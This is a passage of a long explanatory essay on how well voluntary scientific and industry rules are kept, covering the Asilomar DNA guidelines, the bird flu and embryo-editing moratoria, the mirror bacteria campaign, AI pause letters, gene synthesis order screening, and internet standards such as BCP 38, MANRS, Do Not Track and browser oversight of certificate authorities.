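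That record is due to the danger being small, not to the precautions. The geneticist George Church and his colleagues later found that some of the weakened bacteria could survive by feeding on the contents of ordinary *E. coli*, so the barrier that Asilomar's participants were proudest of was less secure than they thought. Cook-Deegan believes that scientists would have broken the guidelines more often if the guidelines had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically doubtful. Biologists followed strict rules for a few years while the evidence for the danger weakened, so nobody found out whether they would have followed them for decades if the danger had proved real and the profits had kept growing.

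### What the meeting left out

Baltimore announced on the opening day that the participants would not discuss weapons or the genetic engineering of people. Berg had chosen most of the guests from within the field. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter demanding that the halt continue until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

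Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha object in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that the scientists defined the problem as one they could solve, the accidental escape of an organism from a laboratory, and so decided for everyone which risks counted. Hurlbut has also criticized the lesson many people draw from the story, that science moves first and law can only try to catch up. Baltimore and Berg answer that the meeting succeeded precisely because it kept to questions on which the participants had some expertise. They told Grace that a similar meeting about stem cells would fail because people disagree about stem cells on religious and moral grounds.

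The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier, but Cambridge's review board is evidence that outsiders would not have wrecked the meeting. Its members had no training in molecular biology, yet they accepted the NIH scheme and added to it. Scientists were not obviously better judges of their own work. Berg noticed that his colleagues often saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. At a meeting on tumour viruses in 1973, Francis Black of Yale had suggested that controlling cancer might justify the loss of five or ten lives. Watson replied that the dead might have no connection with the research or with the fame it brought.

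Leaving out weapons mattered more. One of the meeting's working groups warned that military use might be the greatest danger and asked for a treaty against it. Five Soviet scientists attended, and their spokesman said that scientists could stay united in a politically divided world. The Soviet government was meanwhile building a secret weapons programme, later known as Biopreparat, which used recombinant DNA techniques to make germs more virulent and resistant to antibiotics. Two of the five worked at a Moscow institute whose director, Yuri Ovchinnikov, had urged Soviet leaders to apply molecular biology to weapons.

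No promise among academics could have bound that programme, but a law did not stop it either. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union had ratified it, but the treaty provided for no inspections, so a government that could keep outsiders away from its laboratories had little to fear from breaking it.

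### The pause on bird flu research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. After a public outcry, 39 influenza researchers, including both team leaders, announced in January 2012 that they would pause such work for 60 days. They extended the pause, then ended it themselves a year later, saying that governments had had time to review their rules.

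No laboratory is known to have broken the pause, and it covered most of the field because few laboratories could do this research and most of their leaders had signed. But it was a weaker constraint than this compliance suggests, because both teams had finished the disputed experiments before it began, and both published them in 2012. The researchers gave up a year of follow-up work, and their funders were already reconsidering whether to pay for it.

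The American government then imposed a longer halt. In 2014, laboratory workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and forgotten vials of smallpox were found on the NIH campus. That October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. It asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. The NIH exempted some projects, but the funding pause lasted until December 2017, three times as long as the researchers' own moratorium. Like the DNA guidelines, it bound researchers who depended on federal grants but not laboratories with other funding, in the United States or abroad.

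### Gene-edited babies

CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of altering DNA, made it possible to edit human embryos and so change traits their descendants would inherit. In March 2015 several groups of scientists urged colleagues not to start pregnancies with edited embryos. Berg and Baltimore were among them. *Trust in Science* points out that they presented the new debate as a direct continuation of Asilomar. An international summit that December declared such pregnancies irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement.

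In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. This time the people able to break the rule included far more than a few dozen specialists who knew one another, because many laboratories have the skills to edit an embryo and a fertility clinic can carry out the other steps. Several scientists abroad had known of the plan or the pregnancy, and some had objected to him in private, but none warned the public.

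He also hoped for fame, so he was bound to reveal what he had done. In the 1970s the same incentive had helped the halt hold, because an experiment could be exposed and its bacteria destroyed. His experiment was exposed only after the children were born, too late to undo it. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Scientists' condemnation and the prison sentence may have deterred others. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos, but no birth has followed. There is still pressure to edit embryos, however, and American start-ups began raising money for research on it in 2025.

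### Mirror bacteria

The most recent campaign opposes the creation of mirror bacteria, and it began long before anyone could make one. Many of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, which differ as a left-hand glove does from a right-hand one. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the reversed forms. Chemists can already make some reversed molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and that few natural enemies could eat or infect it. They asked researchers not to make one and funders not to pay for the attempt.

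There is good evidence that the halt changed at least one scientist's plans. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell, but she gave up the work and co-wrote the warning. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. At the end of 2026 no treaty requires the halt, which still depends on commitments by scientists and funders. Its supporters are still working out where it should begin. For example, a mirror version of the ribosome, which makes proteins, would help drug makers but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

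The rule against making mirror bacteria has been easy to keep so far. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody has had to abandon a nearly finished one, and few people stand to make money from it. The rule will be harder to keep if making one becomes cheap. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences, but no similar screening yet covers all the ingredients of a mirror cell.

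### When AI researchers tried the same

The moratoria that held had several things in common. The people who called for them did the work themselves, so their own restraint covered much of the field. They named particular experiments, so others could tell whether someone had broken the rule. Few laboratories did the work, their members wanted to publish, and a funder could back the rule with money. No one had to give up a large profit that was within reach. The call against editing embryos also named a specific act and came from leading scientists, but it did not cover the many people elsewhere who could do it.

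In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity focused on the risks of advanced technology, brought AI researchers to Asilomar. They agreed on 23 principles, which thousands of people signed, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, and Elon Musk. Under one principle, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018. But they did not require anyone to stop a particular experiment or run a particular test, so it was nearly impossible to show that a signer had broken them. The call for cooperation did not prevent the competition that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

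In March 2023, the same institute published a far more specific open letter, calling on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI.

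No leading developer paused training for the six months the letter requested. Most signers were not training a large model, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Elon Musk signed, but he launched xAI the same year. xAI released its first model in November, and Google released Gemini in December. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so even if OpenAI had paused for six months, the letter might not have been the reason.

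A halt to AI training is also harder to keep than a halt to cloning experiments. A company can train a model for months in secret and earn money from it without publishing how it works. AI companies got their money from investors who wanted them to move faster, not from a public agency that could cut off their grants. Two months before the letter, Microsoft had extended its partnership with OpenAI in a deal reportedly worth ten billion dollars. By the autumn of 2026, when the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slower pace, they had far more to lose by stopping than Berg and his colleagues had.

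## How well does the gene synthesis industry police its own orders?

Some makers of synthetic DNA have screened their customers' orders since the early 2000s, and in 2009 the largest companies adopted a common protocol that no law required. Screening is an ongoing expense and sometimes sends buyers to competitors that ask fewer questions, whereas biologists who postponed an experiment risked, at worst, losing their lead over colleagues.

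### What the companies sell and how they screen

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer submits a sequence online, written in the four letters of the genetic code, and receives the DNA by post. Some orders are for whole genes, which are hundreds or thousands of letters long. Others are for oligonucleotides, or oligos, short single strands that laboratories use in routine work and can also join into longer pieces. Some manufacturers sell benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory.

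Most customers are drug companies, universities and contract laboratories doing ordinary research. But in 2002, three scientists in New York State built an infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA without starting from any virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) also recounts how a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short piece of the smallpox genome in 2006. He used an invented company name and had the DNA sent to a house in London.

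Screening starts with software that compares each order with sequences from dangerous microbes and toxins. These microbes share many genes with harmless relatives, so a match often doesn't indicate a threat and an expert has to interpret it. Staff also check that the customer exists, works at a real institution and is not on a government list of barred buyers. If the order still looks suspicious, the company asks what the DNA is for. It then fills or refuses the order, sometimes alerts the authorities, and keeps a record that investigators could use later.

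### The standards war of 2009

A 2004 American law made it a crime, with a minimum of 25 years in prison, to make smallpox virus without permission. It defined the virus so broadly that gene synthesis companies feared abetting a felony by filling an innocent order. In 2006 seven of them formed a consortium, partly to lobby for better-designed rules before anything went wrong. They set up a channel with the FBI for reporting suspicious orders, but the consortium relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive, according to *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology.

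Five German companies founded the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), which drafted a code of conduct. Under the code, software would compare each order with GenBank, the American public database of DNA sequences, and human experts would determine the closest match. The experts' time was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. In the summer of 2009, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of California, proposed a faster and cheaper but less thorough method that didn't use experts. Their software would check orders against a predefined list of worrying sequences, which the companies would keep up to date.

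Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, called the contest "a standards war that is a race to the bottom" in a news report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. He feared that one large company with a lower standard could lead the others to lower theirs. But critics pointed out that the automated method was weaker than what many firms already did, and its proponents had withdrawn it by September. The IASB finished its code on 3 November. On 19 November, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined three other companies, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The consortium's protocol required human review of possible matches, which GeneArt and DNA2.0 had previously wanted to drop.

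Maurer had helped write the German code, so he was not a neutral observer. When it was finished, he said in Scientific American's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that the war would end if enough companies signed up. In his later book on private regulation, *Self-Governance in Science*, he looks for the roots of private power in economics. In 2009, both customers and governments were paying attention. A drug company has reason to prefer a careful supplier, because a scandal over its supplier could cost it far more than it spends on synthetic DNA. American officials had been working on screening guidance since 2007, and they published a draft eight days after the IGSC's founding. A weak industry standard might have led them to write a stricter one.

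Two large companies had announced a cheaper screening practice but gave it up under pressure. This is better evidence that companies were constrained than most voluntary codes provide. However, the German code largely matched what many suppliers were already doing, and the IGSC's protocol was very similar to that code. The pressure probably did more to keep screening from getting worse than to improve it.

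### What members promise

IGSC's five founding companies claimed about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity in *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The trade magazine GEN counted 40 to 50 gene synthesis companies at the time, so at least 35 smaller ones shared the remaining 20 percent.

Members agreed to screen the complete sequence of every gene order, including the proteins it could encode, and to screen every customer. They also agreed to keep records for at least eight years and to obey existing laws on dangerous biological material. The founding announcement was weaker on refusing and reporting orders, where members only reserved the right to turn down an order and to notify the authorities.

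The consortium later tightened the protocol. Since 2017 members have promised to supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research. In 2020 the consortium recommended screening large pools of oligos, and since 2024 members may not sell DNA from regulated pathogens to a reseller that does not identify the final user. Members also warn one another about orders that cause serious concern, so when one member refuses a buyer, the others may already know to be careful.

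*Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019) describes how a company joins the consortium. Diggans and Leproust work for Twist Bioscience, a large DNA maker and an officer of the consortium. An applicant gets help building its screening system and then has to run a set of test sequences through it. The consortium does not routinely retest members after admitting them. Each company keeps the details of its system private, so a member that cut its reviewing staff or let its software fall out of date might go unnoticed for years.

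Diggans and Leproust wanted companies to let skilled outsiders regularly attack their systems, a practice called red teaming. Twist had just done so and had shared the results with other IGSC members. Progress toward a common test has been slow, partly because governments have not said clearly which sequences a company should flag. An IGSC working group published a plan for test sets in 2024 and became a separate body, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium. By June 2026 that body had issued no test sets or standards.

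### What outside tests found

In 2023 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, and two colleagues ordered DNA fragments that suppliers should have questioned. Thirty-six of the 38 suppliers they approached shipped them. Twelve of the companies in the test were members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC).

The consortium called the study misleading. It said the suppliers knew that the orders came from people connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customers correctly. This reply has some force, because checking customers is half of the system and suppliers might have asked an unknown buyer more questions. But if the members did follow the protocol, then the protocol itself is at fault for allowing orders that it should have stopped, and even perfect compliance would not fix that.

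Kane and Parker, who published interviews with 18 companies in 2024, also found uneven practice. The companies said they treated every order as potentially dangerous until they had checked it, but they differed in how sensitive their screening was and how they monitored it. Kane and Parker blamed the lack of standardized oversight.

A later test examined the screening software instead of the companies. In *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported that AI protein-design tools could produce versions of dangerous proteins that some screening programs failed to recognise. The team, which included scientists from Microsoft, IDT and Twist, helped develop a software fix. Epstein and colleagues report that the programs then flagged 97 percent of the malicious orders. The industry had found a weakness and repaired most of it before anyone was known to have exploited it. But the 97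 percent applies only to orders that pass through the repaired software, and does not measure how many companies installed the fix or how well their staff handle the matches.

These tests create a problem for the consortium that film studios and chemical makers do not share. Naming the companies that fail would embarrass them, but it would also show attackers where to buy. Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, therefore want policies to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). The risk of helping attackers limits the consortium's use of publicity, one of the easiest penalties for a private body to impose.

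### Costs, outsiders and machines

*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), which argues for compulsory screening, cites an expert estimate that about 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened. That is a large gap, since a determined buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. The share of companies that screen may be lower than the share of orders screened, because big suppliers are the most likely to screen. Monrad and colleagues aim for more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

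BGI and Tsingke, two of the main Chinese suppliers, have joined the IGSC even though China has no national screening policy. But Hovde and colleagues could find only one Chinese company that had declared that it met the US government's screening standard.

Cost helps explain which companies stay out. Diggans and Leproust write that interpreting a match generally takes someone with a doctorate in bioinformatics, and that the cost of screening stays fairly fixed while the price of DNA falls. Screening therefore takes up a growing share of the price, which gives companies that skip it a growing advantage. Companies with thin margins or few orders have the least reason to screen.

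Free software has removed part of this cost. In 2020 the World Economic Forum and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security charity, called for a common international screening tool. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), launched in 2024, has since developed one, the Common Mechanism. It is free, and its code is open, so outsiders can check it for faults. SecureDNA, which began at MIT in 2019, is also free. It compares orders with its database in encrypted form, so customers don't have to reveal their designs and nobody can mine the database for dangerous sequences. A small supplier that uses these tools still has to pay someone to review the matches, and IBBIS cannot require any supplier to use its software.

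Two developments have weakened the companies' position as a checkpoint. The first is that short pieces of DNA have become easier to assemble into genes. Screening very short sequences one at a time produces many false alarms, so Diggans and Leproust suggest that software should first work out what a customer could build from everything in an order. This does not help if the customer buys the pieces from different suppliers. To detect this, companies would have to share order information, which their customers regard as trade secrets. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (2026) argues for a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that share such information.

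The second development is the benchtop synthesizer. A laboratory that owns one no longer sends its sequences to a supplier, so screening has to happen inside the machine or over its internet connection. The manufacturer can vet the first buyer, but the machine may change hands later.

### From guidance to law

At first, the American government only advised companies to screen their orders. In October 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published guidance that *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes as the first national screening guidance in the world. It asked suppliers of double-stranded DNA to check their customers and to look for dangerous stretches of 200 letters or more hidden in longer orders. Even scientists with federal grants did not have to follow it, and some in the industry thought it weaker than their own rules. A 2015 report from the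 J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, nonetheless found that suppliers widely complied. It added that the government could give suppliers a strong incentive to screen by requiring its grantees to buy only from those that did.

HHS revised its guidance in 2023, lowering the screening threshold to 50 nucleotides and adding oligos, RNA and benchtop machines. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which, from 26 April 2025, researchers with federal grants would have to buy from suppliers that declared that they screened orders. The government had not yet settled how to verify those declarations when President Trump ordered agencies on 5 May 2025 to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

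The replacement came 15 months late. While it was pending, Epstein and colleagues heard from academic researchers who were unsure which rules applied. The order had removed the old screening requirement for suppliers to federal grantees, and no new one existed yet in January 2026, but Hovde and colleagues wrote that month that these suppliers already had to screen. The large suppliers kept screening without a requirement, which is modest evidence that their screening did not depend on the funding rule. However, they had good reason to expect a new rule, and stopping for a year would have saved them little.

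The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life-science money will have to buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, these suppliers must send orders for sequences of 50 or more letters to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

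The policy fixes two weaknesses in the private system. NIST will test suppliers' and screeners' defences by attacking them, so a company can no longer rely on its own declaration. New benchtop machines must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST checks. The penalties resemble those behind the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines but go further. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

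Most of this lies ahead. The table shows where the main measures stand in December 2026.

| Place | Measure | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and through them their suppliers | Issued, with duties phased in until October 2027 |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 | All companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the country | Introduced in January 2026, not law |
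| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Suppliers and users | Published, voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | All businesses making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU | Not yet law, adoption expected in 2027 |

No federal law yet requires every American supplier to screen orders. Older laws make a company liable if it sends certain regulated sequences to someone without authorisation, which gives even a careless supplier some reason to check. A second bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced in the House of Representatives and sent to committee in August 2026 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. The EU proposal has the heaviest penalties, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue (Mehta and Hopkins, *Nucleic acid synthesis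 screening at an inflection point*, 2026).

The American policy may affect more orders than it formally covers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers that want to sell to the federally funded part of that market will have to meet the standard. A supplier with both public and private customers may find it simpler to screen them all. But nothing requires it to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start screening. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

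Scientists have pointed out other gaps, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of coverage in *Science*. Esvelt welcomed the policy but worries about fragments shorter than 50 letters. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. Manufacturers are encouraged, but not required, to take back the many already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

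### Why the companies want a law

Many of the companies that wrote the voluntary rules now ask the government for compulsory ones. Twist and Ginkgo Bioworks, another biotechnology company, have endorsed bills that would require screening. Their main reason is that companies that pay for experts lose sales to those that don't. Nearly all the suppliers and customers whom Hovde and colleagues interviewed also complained that nobody had defined "good enough" screening. Suppliers could not tell whether they were spending too much or too little, and customers could not predict which orders would be held up. A legal standard would address both complaints, and a company that met it would be better protected in court if someone misused its product.

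Gene synthesis companies also share a reputation, as chemical makers did after Bhopal. Hovde and colleagues report that industry representatives have warned that even a near miss could do great damage if the public blamed gene synthesis for it, so careful suppliers want careless ones held to the same rule. In a June 2026 open letter, published by GEN as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), researchers, technologists and former White House officials asked Congress to require screening and record-keeping. They called the evidence on present threats mixed but saw a real possibility that AI will weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach.

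One objection to mandatory screening is that large companies could use it to burden small competitors. Hovde and colleagues reply that about four companies already control much of the bulk market because of their manufacturing costs, that screening tools are free, and that small specialists know their customers well. This is mostly convincing, but if screening costs almost nothing, companies gain little by skipping it, which weakens the argument that competition discourages screening. The most likely way to reconcile the two arguments is that screening is cheap per order for a large company but expensive for a small supplier that has to hire its first expert. A mandate would then burden small companies more unless the rules allowed them simpler checks.

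Some researchers think screening is largely for show. They argue that universities already oversee dangerous work and that turning DNA into a working pathogen takes practical skill that can't be learned from a sequence. Gronvall, who supports screening, adds that a person can alter existing microbes without ordering synthetic genes, and she wants more spent on vaccines and hospitals. These points limit what screening can achieve, but they are weak reasons to leave it voluntary, because checks that cost little are worth having even if they stop only some attackers.

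A more serious worry is that law is slow to change. *Double-Edged DNA* favoured voluntary guidelines with government encouragement because formal regulations are hard to update when technology changes. The American guidance of 2010 went 13 years without a revision. The consortium was only somewhat faster, taking eight years to publish the second version of its protocol. NTI wants Congress to have the Commerce Department write binding rules and review them every two years, which would be more often than either the government or the consortium has managed so far.

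## When do internet standards bodies get their rules followed?

Gene synthesis companies are asking for a law because they can't make their competitors screen orders. The engineers who write the internet's technical rules can't force outsiders to follow them either, yet nearly every computer in the world follows the most important ones. Outsiders have followed their safety rules much less, except where browser makers could shut out anyone who broke them.

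### How the IETF makes a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes many of the standards that computers use to exchange data, including those for email. Mueller and Yoo note that it has no headquarters or formal membership. Anyone can join its mailing lists or attend its three meetings a year.

A standard begins as an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may post and that lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. If enough people care about the problem, a working group adopts the draft and argues over it, mostly by email. The group's chairs look for "rough consensus", which means that the group has dealt with every serious objection, though not necessarily to the objector's satisfaction. They don't count votes, so a company gains little by sending fifty employees. At meetings they sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal to gauge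 support. After a last call for objections, a steering group reviews the text, and the IETF publishes it as a numbered document called an RFC ("request for comments"). The engineers also value "running code", programs that already work. To reach the highest grade, a standard needs at least two independent programs that work together, and it must be in wide use.

The IETF can't punish anyone who ignores its standards, because it has no members to expel, no contracts to enforce and no power to issue fines. An RFC published on 1 April 2021 established a "Protocol Police", a joke that depends on engineers knowing that no such force exists.

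Most IETF standards don't need an enforcer. A company whose mail servers format messages in their own way can't exchange mail with anyone else, so it discovers the problem at once and is itself harmed by it. This is an assurance game, in which each party does best to follow the standard as long as the others do, and nearly everyone already does. The same incentives make an old standard hard to replace while it still works. The IETF published IPv6, a new addressing system, in the 1990s because the old addresses were running out, and roughly half of Google's users still connect without it.

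Safety rules are different. A network that lets its customers attack strangers still connects perfectly well, and it saves the expense of stopping them.

### Forged return addresses

Every packet of data on the internet carries the addresses of its sender and its recipient. Networks need only the recipient's address to deliver it, so a sender can forge its own address, which is called spoofing. Attackers use spoofing in denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. They send small requests to many servers, giving the victim's address as the sender's, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. *Peer(ing) Pressure* (Collier and Clayton, 2024) gives the example of a time server that can answer a 76-byte request with 46,800 bytes. With enough such servers, an attacker who sends 1 gigabit per second could in principle direct 500 gigabits per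 second at the victim.

The operator of the network where a packet starts can best stop forged source addresses, because it knows which addresses belong to its customers. In 1998 two engineers asked every network to drop outgoing packets that carried any other source address. *Network Ingress Filtering* (Ferguson and Senie, 2000) restated the rule as BCP 38, part of the IETF's series of "best current practices".

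Filtering takes staff time, and a mistake can cut off paying customers, while the benefit goes to other networks. A network that filters still receives forged traffic from everyone else. *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) attributes slow adoption to this mismatch and reports gaps in filtering at 250 of 334 internet providers. One engineer told Collier and Clayton that some hosting companies know their customers are spoofing traffic and possibly charge them extra for it.

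Breaches are also hard to see from outside, because a full test has to send forged packets from within the network. CAIDA, a research centre at the University of California, San Diego, has volunteers run a program that does this. *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, by Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, found that at least a quarter of the networks tested in the year to August 2019 let forged packets out, and that filtering had not measurably increased in a decade. In CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*, a running tally of the past year's tests, 202 of the 777 networks tested over a direct connection (26 percent) let at least some forged packets out.

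The true share may be higher, because many of the volunteers are engineers who are already trying to fix their networks. In *Source Address Validation Deployment Status*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added remote scans to the volunteers' tests in January 2026. Of the networks they could assess, 86 percent showed no filtering of outgoing packets and only 11 percent filtered consistently. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the scans can detect a network that doesn't filter but can't confirm one that does. Even by the volunteers' figure, a quarter of networks still break the rule 26 years after BCP 38.

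A network can pass the CAIDA test that volunteers run without filtering everything it should. In *Martians Among Us*, Anghel, Lone and colleagues (2025) looked for packets whose sender addresses should never appear on the public internet, such as the addresses that home routers assign to laptops. More than 13,000 networks let such packets through between 2017 and 2023. Of those with a recent CAIDA test, nearly 63 percent had passed.

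### What the MANRS programme changed

In 2014 a group of network operators started Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), a programme hosted by the non-profit Internet Society. An internet provider that joins must keep its contact details current, register the routes to its own addresses in a public database, and check the routes its customers announce, to stop anyone from diverting other people's traffic by claiming their addresses. Blocking forged packets is compulsory for the large networks that store and deliver web content but optional for ordinary internet providers.

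Members of MANRS mostly follow its compulsory rules. *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) found that more than 95 percent of member networks registered their routes properly and over 83 percent filtered out false ones. Members did better than non-members, though this may be because careful networks joined first. Registering routes also protects a network's own addresses, so that rule is less of a burden than it seems.

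The optional rule has achieved much less. Luckie and colleagues examined 108 member networks that had been tested, probably by visitors rather than the members' own engineers. A quarter of these networks let forged packets out, compared with 22 percent of networks in general. The Internet Society sends members private monthly reports on their conduct but doesn't publicly name those that fall short. According to Wang and colleagues, only 1.6 percent of all networks are members.

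Complaints have done little better. CAIDA sent 1,877 private emails to networks that failed its test and saw no measurable effect. It also publishes monthly lists of offenders. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025) named the network ACS-INTERNET, which volunteers had first found failing the test in September 2016. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) recorded it as fixed, nine and a half years after that first test.

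Peer pressure worked better once engineers aimed it at particular attacks. From April 2021 Richard Clayton, a Cambridge academic, posted a weekly list of the largest and fastest attacks in a private chat channel, and engineers at big networks searched their traffic records for the source. Google had tried to press other networks on its own and failed. Some of them could block only the forged packets bound for Google. Clayton was neutral, the work took an engineer about half an hour a week, and nobody wanted colleagues to see their network on the list.

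The share of denial-of-service attacks that used forged addresses fell from about half to about a third. Collier and Clayton credit the campaign, but Clayton helped run it, and part of the change comes from a rise in attacks that need no forgery. If they are right, the campaign reduced harm even though the share of networks that let forged traffic out hardly changed, probably because it targeted the few networks that attackers were using.

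### Do Not Track

In December 2010 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, backed a simple way for people to refuse tracking by advertisers. Within months, Firefox and Internet Explorer users could ask websites, and the advertisers on their pages, not to track them from site to site. Their browsers did this by adding a short line, "DNT: 1", to every request they sent to a website. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, set up a working group to decide what a company that received the signal had to do.

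Sending the signal was easy, but browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates couldn't agree on what counted as tracking. Compromise looked possible in February 2012, when the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade groups, promised at a White House event that its members would start honouring a browser signal. Three months later Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send it by default. Advertisers had expected only a minority of users to opt out, and they objected that a default setting didn't show what a user had chosen. In October the alliance said that its members could ignore Microsoft's signal. Roy Fielding, an editor of the standard, wrote code that made Apache, then the most widely used web server program, ignore Microsoft's signal too.

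The alliance left the working group in September 2013. The group published a nearly finished specification for the signal in 2015, but few companies adopted it. In January 2019 the W3C closed the group, citing the lack of adoption. Apple then removed the setting from Safari because trackers could use it to help tell users apart.

Advertisers would have lost money by obeying Do Not Track, and users had no easy way to see whether a company obeyed. A company that kept tracking people after receiving the signal could still connect to the internet as well as before, and it had more data to sell. The threat of legislation weakened when bills to require compliance stalled in Congress, which removed the advertisers' main reason to keep negotiating.

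Later developments suggest that the signal lacked a means of enforcement, either technical or legal. Safari and Firefox began blocking most tracking cookies by default, which does not require a website's cooperation. In 2020 a group of privacy advocates and companies launched a similar signal, Global Privacy Control, which businesses covered by California's privacy law must honour. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid 1.2 million dollars to settle the state's claims that it had ignored the signal, among other violations. From January 2027 California will also require browsers to offer such a signal.

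### How browser makers discipline certificate companies

Browsers are also responsible for the clearest success among internet safety rules. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks that it has reached the bank and not an impostor by relying on a certificate, a digital document in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the server belongs to that web address. Every browser has a list of authorities it trusts and shows a full-page warning if a certificate comes from anyone else. Traditionally, any authority on the list could vouch for any website, so one careless company could endanger every site.

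Since 2005, certificate authorities and browser makers have negotiated common rules in a consortium, the CA/Browser Forum. The rules cover how an authority must check an applicant, how long a certificate may last and how fast the authority must cancel a faulty one. The forum does not punish authorities that break the rules, but each browser maker decides which authorities to trust, and websites have almost no reason to buy certificates from an authority that a major browser no longer trusts.

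Browser makers can quickly stop trusting a certificate authority, as they did with DigiNotar, a small Dutch one, in 2011. That summer an intruder used DigiNotar's systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but kept it quiet. In late August an Iranian user reported a warning in Chrome, which appeared because DigiNotar wasn't on the browser's built-in list of authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trusted authorities within days, and it went bankrupt in September.

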